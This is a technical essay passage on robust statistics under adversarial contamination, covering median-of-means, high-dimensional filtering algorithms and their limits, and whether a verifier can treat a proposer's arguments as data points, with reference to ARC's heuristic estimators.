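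de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, give the corresponding results for the median of means, against the same replacing adversary. If the variance is finite, the lasting error is again of order σ√ε, which is the best possible, and the rule can cope with ε up to 0.4. For symmetric distributions such as the normal, it falls to order σε if the block size stays fixed as the sample grows.

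The median of means does less well on lopsided distributions, even if extreme values are very rare. Larger blocks have more symmetrical averages, but planted numbers spoil a larger share of them. Blocks of m numbers leave an error of roughly σ/m from lopsidedness and σε√m from the planted numbers. These are equal when m is about ε^(−2/3), giving a total error of about σε^(2/3). de Juan and Mazuelas prove that no choice of block size improves on this order for all such distributions, whereas the trimmed mean achieves an error close to σε. If one number in a thousand is corrupted, then, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.01σ for the median of means and close to 0.001σ for the trimmed mean.

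The verifier must also choose the block size to suit the distribution, an adjustment the trimmed mean does not need. Blocks large enough to be safe for every distribution with finite variance leave an error of order √ε even if the data are normal.

None of these guarantees directly shows whether an adversary could change a particular decision. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, therefore ask what share of the data an adversary must replace to move an estimate by a given amount, rather than arbitrarily far. They derive an exact formula for a family of rules that includes Huber's estimator. The share is also easy to calculate for the median of a large standard normal sample. Moving the median by 0.25 requires replacing 10 per cent of the data, moving it by 1 requires 34 per cent and moving it by 2 requires 48 per cent. If a verifier acts when the median exceeds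 0.2, an adversary can trigger that action by replacing 8 per cent of the data, even though the median's breakdown point is one half.

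## How do the efficient algorithms for many dimensions work?

A single consideration often bears on several linked quantities. A study of a minimum-wage rise, for example, may bear on employment, hours, prices and profits. If each consideration gives a rough estimate of d quantities, it is a point in d-dimensional space, and the verifier wants to find the centre of the honest points. The error is the straight-line distance between the verifier's estimate and the true centre, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the d coordinates.

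Efficient robust methods for many dimensions date from 2016, half a century after Huber's theory for a single number. The examples below extend the earlier set-up to many dimensions. Ten per cent of the points are planted, and the coordinates of each honest point are independent and standard normal.

### Small errors in every coordinate add up

The simplest method takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose the adversary plants its points at +50 in every coordinate. Each median is then off by 0.14, as it was with a single number, and the same planted points do this damage in all coordinates at once. The total error is

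√(0.14² + 0.14² + … + 0.14²) = 0.14 × √d

which is 1.4 in 100 dimensions and 14 in 10,000. By comparison, the plain average of 100,000 honest points in 100 dimensions is typically off by only about 0.03.

Another candidate is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Its error can also grow in proportion to ε√d.

Discarding outliers before averaging also fails. In 100 dimensions, the squares of an honest point's coordinates add up to about 100, so nearly all honest points lie between 8 and 12 from the centre. An adversary who controls a tenth of the points can place them all at distance 10 in the same direction. Each looks ordinary, but together they shift the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1. In 10,000 dimensions, honest points lie about 100 from the centre, so the adversary can shift the mean by 10 in the same way.

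The errors of the coordinate-wise median all point along the diagonal, the direction in which every coordinate rises equally. If the verifier projected the sample onto the diagonal, the median of the projected values would be off by 0.14 instead of 1.4. The *Tukey median*, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, in effect makes this check in every direction. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For normal data, its error is proportional to ε regardless of the number of dimensions, and no estimator can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

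Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so it probably has no algorithm that stays fast as the dimension d grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method that takes a one-dimensional median in each of many directions and then reconciles the results. The number of directions grows exponentially with d. If it only doubled with each added dimension, d = 100 would require 2¹⁰⁰ directions, or about 10³⁰.

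*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 1997 retrospective in which Huber complained about this situation. He wanted methods that could handle a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns, which seemed to him to rule out all the recent proposals.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), which the same six researchers first released in 2016, gives the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another efficient method, also in 2016. Its error grows with the dimension, but only as √(ln d), which is about 2 for 100 dimensions and 3 for 10,000.

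### Planted points that move the mean raise the variance

The new methods look for a suspicious direction, as the Tukey median does, but they judge each direction by its variance. Suppose the planted points, a share ε of the sample, move the mean by Δ in some direction. The honest points average 0 in that direction, so the planted points must average Δ/ε. The variance in that direction is then at least

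(1 − ε) × 1 + ε(1 − ε) × (Δ/ε)² = (1 − ε)(1 + Δ²/ε)

The first term on the left is the spread of the honest points, and the second comes from the gap between the honest and the planted points. If the planted points also differ from each other, the variance is even higher. When Δ is well above ε, the increase is roughly Δ²/ε.

With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the planted points lie 10 away on average and raise the variance from 1 to about 9.9. A shift of 0.5 gives a variance of at least 3.15, and a shift of 0.3 gives at least 1.71. A shift of 0.1 can leave the variance at 0.99, so checking the variance may not detect it.

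The adversary could avoid a large variance in any one direction by scattering its points. If it placed 10,000 of the sample's 100,000 points at distance 10 in random directions, the verifier might be unable to tell them from honest ones, but they would mostly cancel out and shift the mean by only about 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that the verifier only has to find groups of planted points that shift the mean in the same direction, not every planted point.

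The argument also works in reverse. If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, then, with ε the adversary's share,

distance from the sample mean to the true mean ≤ C × (δ + √(ελ))

where C is a constant and δ measures how well behaved the honest data are. A verifier can therefore check the largest variance and, if it is near normal, trust the ordinary mean without knowing which points are planted.

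The verifier can easily find the direction of largest variance. It computes the covariance matrix, a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. In 100 dimensions the matrix has 10,000 entries, and they determine the variance in every direction. The direction of largest variance is the matrix's top eigenvector, which standard software finds by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the matrix until the vector's direction settles. No comparable shortcut exists for finding the direction in which the median has the largest error.

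### The filter

A *filter* repeats this check and removes suspicious points until the variance looks normal:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction of largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what honest data would give, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, and return to step 1.

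Suppose there are 100,000 points in 100 dimensions, and 10,000 of them are planted at distance 10 in one direction. They shift the mean by 1, so each planted point is 9 from the mean and has a score of 9² = 81. The honest points score 2 on average, 1 from their own variance and 1 because the mean has moved away from their centre. The planted points therefore account for 810,000 of the total score of 990,000, although they are only a tenth of the sample.

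One version of the filter removes each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Here it removes every planted point and about 2,200 of the 90,000 honest ones. The mean's error along that direction falls from 1 to about 0.03, and the variance is close to 1 again. Another version reduces each point's weight by that same fraction, which leaves planted points with no weight and takes about 2.5 per cent from honest points on average.

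If the verifier knows the shape of the honest distribution, it can choose a cut-off more precisely. Fewer than one in a million standard normal values lie more than 5 from the centre. If a tenth of the sample lies that far out, almost all of those points must be planted, and the verifier can discard them together. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2019) compares this to false-discovery control in statistical testing, which aims to keep false positives to a small share of the results flagged. The filter looks for a cut-off beyond which there are several times more points than expected. When the verifier knows only that the honest variance is limited, it has no expected count to compare with, so it chooses the cut-off at random.

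### What the honest data must be like

A filter removes some honest points, and the adversary may already have deleted others. The method therefore works only if the honest data keep roughly the same mean and variance when any small part of them is removed. Diakonikolas and Kane call this condition *stability*. It is unrelated to the stability of arguments in a debate, which comes up later.

A set of honest points is (ε, δ)-stable if every subset containing at least a share 1 − ε of the points meets two conditions along every direction. The subset's mean must lie within δ of the true mean, and its average squared distance from the true mean must lie within δ²/ε of 1. The condition on the mean alone is called *resilience*.

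In a large normal sample with variance 1, deleting the lowest 10 per cent of points along some direction moves the mean by 0.195. Deleting the 10 per cent of points furthest from the centre, counting both sides together, lowers the variance to about 0.62. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.195, the mean may move by up to δ and the variance may change by up to δ²/ε = 0.38, so both changes are just within the limits.

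An adversary can exploit this slack while keeping the variance at or below 1. If it may only add points, it can move the mean by about 0.105. If it may replace points, it can first delete the lowest tenth, which moves the mean by 0.195 and lowers the variance to 0.71. It can then add the same number of points 2 above the new mean. The total shift is 0.39 and the variance is still exactly 1, so a verifier who checked only variances would not detect the change.

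Stability also explains why a filter removes more bad weight than good on average. A cautious version scores only the share ε of points furthest from the mean in the suspicious direction. Some of these may be good points, but stability limits how much a small group of good points can contribute to the variance. In normally distributed data with variance 1, the most extreme tenth of points contributes 0.44, while the planted points in the example above contribute 8.1.

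Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for small enough ε and δ, the planted points account for at least half of the total score whenever the excess variance is above 8δ²/ε. Each round then removes, on average, at least as many planted points as honest ones. Since the adversary planted at most εn points, this also limits how many honest points the algorithm removes on average.

Random removal can still discard too many honest points in a particular run. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least two thirds, the share of honest points missing, including those the adversary deleted, never exceeds 6ε. Down-weighting involves no chance, because every point loses exactly its share of weight, but it can need more rounds, since each round may bring only one point's weight to zero.

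### Guarantees and running times

How small the final error can be depends on what the verifier knows about the honest points. "Known covariance" means that it knows how much they vary in each direction, so it can rescale the data to have a variance of 1 everywhere. Diakonikolas and Kane give guarantees of this form, all up to constant factors and some up to logarithms in the number of points:

| Honest data | Lasting error | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 | Points needed |
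|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.021 | d/ε² |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.32σ | 0.10σ | d/ε |

The dimension affects how many points the verifier needs but not the error that remains once it has them. For the second and third rows, no method can improve the error by more than a constant factor. If 1 per cent of the points are corrupted, the error when only a limit on the variance is known is about five times the error for normal data with known covariance.

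A verifier of arguments will rarely know the covariance. If it knows only that the honest variance is at most σ², it cannot tell whether a direction with a variance of 0.9σ² is naturally spread out or contains planted points. It could estimate the covariance robustly as well, but that takes many more points, about d²/ε² for the known efficient method on normal data. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, cite a lower bound indicating that a broad class of efficient methods cannot get below an error of order √ε with far fewer than d² points, which is a million considerations for 1,000 linked quantities.

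Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) show in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* that the verifier does not need to know the variance of the honest values if it is the same in every direction. Their methods also adapt to how rare extreme honest values are, which earlier methods often needed as an input. Each step requires computing only one top eigenvector.

The guarantees for these simple procedures hold only when they trim less than one third of the weight. Earlier work had shown that a reweighting procedure can settle on an answer arbitrarily far from the best one if it trims one third or more. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson saw the same threshold in numerical tests of all four methods they studied. A verifier that uses these procedures should therefore want more than two thirds of its considerations to be honest, even though the general theory allows ε up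 to one half.

If the verifier does not know ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for a series of guesses, each a fixed factor larger than the last, then using a tournament to compare the resulting distributions with the data. This works for families such as the normal, where the verifier can calculate how many points to expect in any region under each distribution. The method would be harder to apply to arguments whose distribution nobody can write down.

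The filter's running time depends on how the adversary arranges its points. If they all lie in the same direction from the centre, one round may be enough, as in the example. But the adversary can also spread them across many perpendicular directions. With ten groups, each 1 per cent of the sample and 10 from the centre, the variance is 1.89 in each of the ten directions, and the filter may need ten rounds.

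In the worst case there are d such directions. Each round takes about nd steps, roughly as many as reading the data, so d rounds take about nd². For 100,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is a billion steps, compared with ten million for a single round, ignoring constants and logarithms. An alternative algorithm takes about nd/ε⁶ steps, which is slower here because 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε = 0.1, while d is only 100.

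*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) brought the time down to nearly nd for every ε. Its method scores a point by its distance from the mean in many directions together. A parameter α controls how much more weight the score gives to directions with more variance. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean. With a very large α, only the top direction counts, as in the ordinary filter. Values in between worked better than either extreme, because they catch several groups of planted points in the same round. The name comes from a formula for the entropy of quantum systems, but the algorithm runs on ordinary computers.

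### What efficient algorithms probably cannot do

For normal data with known covariance, the Tukey median's error is proportional to ε and the filter's is proportional to ε√ln(1/ε). The extra factor is only about 1.5 when 10 per cent of the data is corrupted, 2.1 at 1 per cent and 3.7 at one in a million. But there is good evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove it.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, study algorithms that never look at individual points. These algorithms can only request averages, such as the average of the squared third coordinate, and they receive approximate answers. Filters can work this way, and so could every method then known to give useful guarantees for the problem. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that any algorithm of this kind with an error proportional to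 ε needs a running time of at least d raised to a power that grows without limit as ε shrinks.

The proof constructs data that are normal in every direction except one, which the adversary keeps hidden. The true centre along that direction is not at 0, but the adversary adds and deletes points to make it look as though it is. The mean, the variance and the averages of several higher powers match those of an untouched normal distribution centred at 0, so a variance check cannot detect the changes. Averages of sufficiently high powers differ, but in d dimensions there are about dᵐ averages of order m to examine.

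Guessing the direction does not help either. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and the data look almost exactly normal along almost all of them. The verifier would have to try an enormous number of directions before it came close to the hidden one.

This obstacle depends on the adversary's power to delete honest points. If the adversary can only add points, and can't see the honest ones when doing so, an efficient algorithm can reach an error proportional to ε. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, 2023) gives one that runs in almost linear time and needs only about d/ε² points. Withholding honest considerations therefore increases the smallest achievable error and also makes the best estimator harder to compute.

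Lower bounds for one class of algorithms don't rule out success by another. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) extends the evidence to the sum-of-squares family, whose algorithms solve a series of increasingly large optimisation problems and include many of the most powerful known methods. The task is to find a hidden direction along which the first k − 1 moments of the data match those of a normal distribution. In d dimensions, about d points contain enough information to find it, but algorithms in this family need either about d^(k/2) points or more than polynomial time. For d = 100 and k = 6, about 100 points contain enough information, but a polynomial-time algorithm in this family needs about a million.

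Some algorithms belong to neither class. When the distribution along the hidden direction is discrete, lattice-based methods find the direction quickly with about d points. But a little noise makes them fail completely, so they offer no obvious defence against an adversary. Deriving the problem's difficulty from a standard cryptographic assumption would be stronger evidence that it is hard, but for most versions of the hidden-direction problem, nobody has done this.

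Larger gaps appear when the verifier knows that at most k of the d quantities differ from zero, but not which ones. Without an adversary, about k ln d points are enough, and an efficient method exists. With an adversary, the same number is still enough in principle, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that efficient query algorithms need nearly k² points, even if the adversary can only add points. The filter of Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues needs on the order of k² ln d points, so it is close to the best possible for its class. For k = 20 and d = 10,000, k ln d is about 180, while k² ln d is about 3,700.

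Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also found that guarding against corrupted data can require many more data points, however much computing power is available. Suppose the verifier only wants to know whether the centre is at 0 or some fixed distance away. With honest data on d quantities, about √d points are enough, far fewer than it takes to locate the centre. If an adversary can corrupt a share of the data equal to even a hundredth of the distance being tested, the verifier needs about d points, which removes most of the advantage over locating the centre. For 10,000 quantities, the requirement rises from on the order of 100 points to on the order of 10,000.

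### The 2017 experiments and later work

The first theoretical algorithms needed too many points and too much time to be practical. They were also so conservative that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic tests. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the number of points the filter needs in theory and adapted it for real use. They measured distances from the median along the suspicious direction, because planted points distort the mean. They also tuned the cut-off automatically until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of planted points.

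Their main test used artificial data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 points per dimension and 10 per cent contamination. The honest points were normally distributed. For the planted points, they tried several distributions and reported results for one that mixed two groups and had a few unusually large coordinates. They compared the filter with the plain mean, simple pruning, the geometric median, the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and RANSAC, which makes estimates from small random subsets and keeps the most promising one. The benchmark was the mean of the honest points alone, which no real verifier could compute.

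The error grew with the dimension for the plain mean, pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala did much better, and the filter did best, with an error almost identical to the benchmark. A second test estimated the covariance from data with 5 per cent contamination in up to 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001, while its closest rival's was between 0.1 and 2. All the experiments ran on a laptop.

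These results show that the constants hidden in the theory can be small. They are weaker evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined adversary, because the researchers chose the planted points and gave the filter the correct ε. The theorems cover every arrangement of planted points, but only with the larger constants.

The best-known experiment used real genetic data from a 2008 study, in which John Novembre and colleagues reduced the genetic data of each of 1,387 Europeans to two numbers. When they plotted these numbers, the result resembled a map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries close together. The 2017 team took a version of the data with 20 dimensions, rotated it at random and added fake points, which ruined the map. Pruning did not restore it, but filtering made it recognisable again. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala also recovered the map, but with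 more distortion. The team judged the maps by eye because there was no correct answer to measure against.

The filter removed most of the fake points, but it also removed real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues considered this reasonable, because the sample contained only four people from Turkey, who were outliers in a data set made up mostly of Western Europeans. This is less reassuring for someone weighing arguments, because the filter could not distinguish a small group of genuine points from a small group of planted ones. Those four people also provided nearly all the information about Turkey in the data.

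Since then, researchers have made the algorithms faster and less dependent on prior knowledge, and have extended them to other tasks. Pensia and colleagues, for instance, filter the input variables of a regression and then apply a classical robust method such as Huber's to the remaining data. Researchers have studied error bars much less than estimates. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of confidence sets that adapt to contamination in many dimensions.

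A more practical problem is that the theory assumes many more points than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested about a dozen methods on data that don't meet this assumption. With few points, even honest data have a large variance in some direction by chance. For n normally distributed points in d dimensions, the largest variance is typically about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.06 with 1,000 points per dimension, 1.73 with ten and 4 with one. The standard implementation of the filter stops only when the largest variance is below 1 + 3ε ln(1/ε), or 1.69 for ε = 0.1. With ten points per dimension, it would therefore start removing points from an honest sample.

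Anderson and Phillips correct this by adding a term that depends on √(d/n) to the threshold. Several methods then came close to the mean of the honest points, even with fewer points than dimensions. The entropy scores of Dong, Hopkins and Li were the most consistent top performer when the honest data were roughly normal. The corrected methods also improved on the plain mean for the lists of numbers that language and image models use to represent words and pictures, which need not be normally distributed.

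In most of these tests, the adversary planted points. When the adversary deleted genuine points instead, Anderson and Phillips found a consistent error that was hard to avoid and varied little between methods.

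## Can arguments be treated as data points?

The theorems about medians and filters apply to sets of numbers drawn mostly from one honest distribution. To apply them to arguments, a verifier must first decide what counts as one data point and what number to record for it. The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the honest numbers centre on the truth, and a limit on the share of the numbers that the adversary controls.

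### What number does an argument supply?

Some arguments include a numerical estimate. For example, a forecaster who argues that inflation will be 3 per cent next year supplies the data point 3. Most arguments instead give the verifier a reason to adjust an existing estimate, and the size of the adjustment depends on what the verifier has already taken into account.

In an example from number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, setting aside Fermat's last theorem, which rules one out. Treating the fourth powers as unrelated gives 2.8 per cent. Checking a small case by hand lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7 per cent, and accounting for the pattern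 in their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent.

The verifier could record the last argument as 2.2 per cent, as an increase of half a percentage point or as a factor of about 4/3. If that argument had come first, it would have raised the estimate from 2.8 to about 3.7 per cent. The order of the arguments changes the intermediate figures but not the final one. The intermediate figures are successive versions of one estimate, so a verifier has no reason to take their median.

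### Honest errors and the adversary's share

Even when each argument yields a number, the honest numbers may not centre on the truth. Robust estimators find the centre of the honest data, and laboratories can bring that centre closer to the truth by calibrating their instruments. Twelve economists who all rely on the same faulty survey will agree closely, and their median will reproduce the survey's error. If all readings share an error of typical size 1, the median will still be off by about 1 after a million readings.

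The contamination fraction, ε, is also harder to estimate for arguments than for ordinary measurements. Statisticians such as Hampel could judge it for measurements from long experience of copying mistakes, but no such record exists for the arguments of a party with an interest in the outcome. If that party supplies every argument, ε is 1 and none of the earlier guarantees applies, although weaker methods exist for a dishonest majority.

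### Splitting and restating

A verifier who has a limit on ε must still decide what ε is a share of. If ε is a share of the arguments, the proposer can raise its own share without finding any new arguments.

Suppose nine honest engineers estimate the cost of a tunnel at 96, 97, 98 and so on up to 104 million pounds. The proposer argues for 150 million because the route runs through clay. This one argument out of ten moves the median from 100 to 100.5 million. The proposer then presents the clay as four separate arguments, about flooding, subsidence, delay and insurance, each concluding that the tunnel will cost 150 million. These are 4 of the 13 arguments, or 31 per cent, and the median is now 102 million. With nine versions, the proposer supplies half the arguments and the median is 127 million. With ten, the proposer supplies a majority and the median is 150 million.

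Every version may be valid, so a validity check will not stop this. The proposer could also do the reverse by persuading the verifier to group several honest objections as one.

Verifiers who weigh evidence by its strength instead of taking a median are also vulnerable. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who fails to see that signals may be correlated. They prove that a sender with an unlimited number of signals can make this receiver hold any belief the sender chooses, including a different one for each state of the world. If the sender wants the same belief in every state, it can use perfectly correlated signals, which amount to one signal repeated.

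One remedy is to make similar arguments share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) develops such a scheme, mainly for combining test scores when some of the tests are nearly the same. The user places the items in a space where distance measures how different they are. A weighting function then gives every item a positive weight and gives close neighbours similar weights. Adding a near-copy of one item leaves the weights of distant items almost unchanged. Ten versions of the clay argument would therefore have about as much weight as one.

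Rules that remove exact copies are much simpler, but a slight rewording defeats them. Extending them to near-copies takes some care. Suppose an honest argument gets half the weight and three versions of a rival argument share the other half. If the three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems natural to give the third 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each. But as all three versions become nearly identical, the two arrangements become indistinguishable and yet still get different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop this way of dividing weight within a group and construct weights that meet their remaining conditions in Euclidean space.

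Their method requires the user to supply a measure of distance. The measure would have to place the insurance argument close to the clay argument, but place a new reason for high insurance costs far from both. That requires a judgement about content, and a proposer would look for restatements that the measure places far from the original. A proposer could also use the weight sharing to weaken an honest argument, by surrounding it with nine near-copies that end in a different figure. Unless the measure assigns a large distance to that difference, the honest argument keeps only about a tenth of the group's weight.

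### Noisy readings and components

The engineers' figures are *noisy readings*. Each one estimates the whole cost, with some error, so the verifier should average them. A figure far from the others probably contains a large error. A contractor's bills for steel, labour and drilling are *components*. Each covers one part of the cost, so the verifier should add them up. A bill far larger than the others may be for the largest part of the job.

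Robust rules can cause large errors when applied to components. The corrections to the twin-prime estimate, for example, are components that multiply rather than add. The factors for the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are 2, 0.75, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, and their product is about 1.35. A verifier who trims the largest and smallest as outliers discards the two corrections that matter most. The other three multiply to 0.90, so the trimmed corrections lower the estimate by about a tenth, when all five would raise it by about a third.

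Even arguments that estimate the whole quantity are not always noisy readings of it. Christiano and colleagues consider a network of points joined by one-way links, each with a weight. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links. They want to estimate the total weight of all such cycles, which is extremely hard to calculate. A naive estimate uses only the average weight of a link. One argument improves on this estimate by using the links that leave each point, and another by using the links that arrive.

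These two arguments can give very different totals. If all the weights are positive, Christiano and colleagues presume that the two corrections are independent and multiply them. For example, if the first argument doubles the naive estimate and the second triples it, the combined estimate is six times the naive one. Any average or median of the two would be between two and three times the naive estimate. The two arguments are about different features of the network, so the difference between their totals is not noise.

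When a few links carry most of the weight, multiplying the two corrections can give a much worse estimate than the naive one. The calculation assumes links are picked at random, and picking the same heavy link twice violates both conditions at once, so the corrections are not independent. A further argument that allows for repeated links usually gives a better estimate than either of the original two. The verifier therefore needs to understand how the arguments are related before combining them, whereas a robust average uses only their numerical values.

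### The sum of 10,000 terms again

How much damage planted considerations do also depends on whether considerations are readings or components. The earlier sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, has a standard deviation of 1. If the verifier now calculates 400 randomly chosen terms itself and the proposer adds 40 positive ones, the proposer has supplied 40 of the 440 terms, or 9 per cent, a share that robust methods can normally handle.

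If the verifier adds up the terms it has seen and counts the rest as zero, the planted terms move its estimate by 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, less than half of its remaining uncertainty of about 1.

The alternative is to treat the 440 terms as a sample, average them and multiply by 10,000. Without any planted terms, the average of 400 random terms has a standard deviation of 0.01/√400 = 0.0005, which gives an error of about 5 in the total. Guessing zero has a typical error of only 1. The planted terms then shift the scaled-up estimate by

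10,000 × 0.4/440 ≈ 9.1

A robust average does not help. About 240 of the 440 terms are positive, so the median is almost certainly +0.01, and multiplying by 10,000 gives an estimate of 100. Trimming 10 per cent from each end leaves about 196 positive and 156 negative terms and gives 11.4, which is slightly worse than the plain average. The planted terms are genuine terms of the sum and look exactly like the other positive ones, so a robust rule cannot identify and remove them.

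The two-valued terms are particularly unkind to the median, but the difficulty is more general. If N terms each have a standard deviation of s, their sum has a standard deviation of s√N. Robust rules typically leave an error of about εs in the average, which becomes εsN in the total. The ratio of the two is

εsN / (s√N) = ε√N

With N = 10,000, the planted terms add less error than the verifier's original uncertainty only if ε is below about 1 per cent, or four terms among 400. Even if nobody plants anything, sampling error is about √(10,000/400) = 5 times the original uncertainty.

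Scaling up works much better when the average term is unknown. Suppose that, for a reason the verifier hasn't discovered, 80 per cent of the terms are positive, so the true sum is 60. About 320 of the 400 random terms are then positive and 80 negative. With the 40 planted terms included, the scaled-up average is about 64, while the seen terms add up to only 2.8. The plain average is adequate here because a checked term can't be larger than 0.01. Trimming 10 per cent from each end would raise the estimate to about 80, because it removes more than half of the negative terms and few of the positive ones.

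Robust rules are more useful when each consideration is a noisy estimate of the same quantity and a hostile one could contain any number. Suppose 400 forecasters make unrelated errors about next year's inflation, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 40 hostile forecasters join them. Whatever the 40 write, they move the median by at most about 0.13 points, and random errors among the other 400 typically add about 0.06. The share of hostile considerations is the same as in the sum, but the verifier ends up far better informed than any one forecaster.

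Robust averaging therefore suits questions for which many sources can each estimate the whole answer without sharing the same errors. Repeated measurements, forecasts and independent valuations can meet these conditions, but totals built from unrelated parts and chains of corrections like the one for twin primes do not.

### Properties that a heuristic estimator should have

Christiano and colleagues require a heuristic estimator to behave like an expected value, and robust rules conflict with several of their conditions. One condition is *linearity*: the estimate of X + Y must equal the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y, and doubling a quantity must double its estimate. Suppose three considerations each give a reading of two quantities:

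| | Consideration 1 | Consideration 2 | Consideration 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X + Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The verifier estimates each of the two parts at 0 but their total at 1. So a proposer who cannot change any reading can still change the answer by choosing whether to ask about the parts or the total.

No cleverer rule avoids this if it handles each quantity separately. Because the estimator is linear, the estimate must be a weighted sum of the readings with fixed weights, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Christiano and colleagues also require the estimator to get constants right, so if every reading is 7, the estimate should be 7. The weights therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is not zero, and whoever controls the reading with that weight can move the estimate as far as they like.

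The high-dimensional filter gives each consideration a single weight for all the quantities, so within one run its estimates of X and Y add up to its estimate of X + Y. But the weights depend on which quantities the verifier includes and on their units, so adding a question about Z can change the estimate of X.

The estimator must also ignore repetition, so that presenting an argument twice has no more effect than presenting it once. The median of 0, 0 and 1 is 0, but if the proposer repeats the last argument twice more, the values become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the median becomes 1. Removing exact duplicates formally satisfies this requirement, but a proposer who can reword an argument can still have it counted more than once.

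Irrelevant arguments should have no effect either, but a robust average ensures this only if the verifier can recognise and exclude them. Suppose the verifier's default estimate is 0 and five honest considerations all point to 10. If the proposer adds six irrelevant arguments and the verifier records each as "no change from 0", the median falls from 10 to 0.

Finally, the estimator must *respect proofs*. Once it has a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate must never be negative, whatever other arguments it receives. A robust rule that counts the proof as one consideration among many can still give a negative estimate. If the other readings are −3, −2 and −1, their median is −2, and adding a reading of 0 for the proof only raises the median to −1.5.

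The verifier could exempt checked proofs from the limit on influence and move any impossible estimate to the nearest possible value. This corrects the estimate of X but can break linearity again, even for an ordinary average. Suppose the readings of X average −2 and those of an unrestricted quantity Y average 5. Moving the estimate of X to 0 makes the separate estimates sum to 5, but the readings of X + Y still average 3.

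Christiano and colleagues' own best attempt at an estimator can also fail these tests, by giving a negative estimate for a square. In one example, X, Y and Z all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Their method counts the missing covariance as 0, so it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² at −1.2. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. The researchers know how to repair cases like this one, but not how to do so efficiently in general.

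A verifier might reasonably give up some of these properties in exchange for protection. The loss of linearity matters most, because it gives the proposer a new way to influence the answer. The verifier can limit this by fixing the list of quantities before it hears any arguments.

### Never assume that the unseen resembles the seen

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a rule that forbids averaging of this kind. ARC wants its estimators to be *mechanistic*, a term nobody there has fully defined. Under Winer's working definition, an estimator must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. If a neural network makes few errors on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not extrapolate from that to a low average error rate. The rule also covers every component of the network and anything the estimator builds from those components.

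ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme case. A simple argument suggests that a network's average output over all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs is 0, but the output is 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried. A sampling estimator would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator, following the deductive rule for sums, should return 100/2ⁿ. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the mechanistic estimator may not answer 1 until somebody supplies it.

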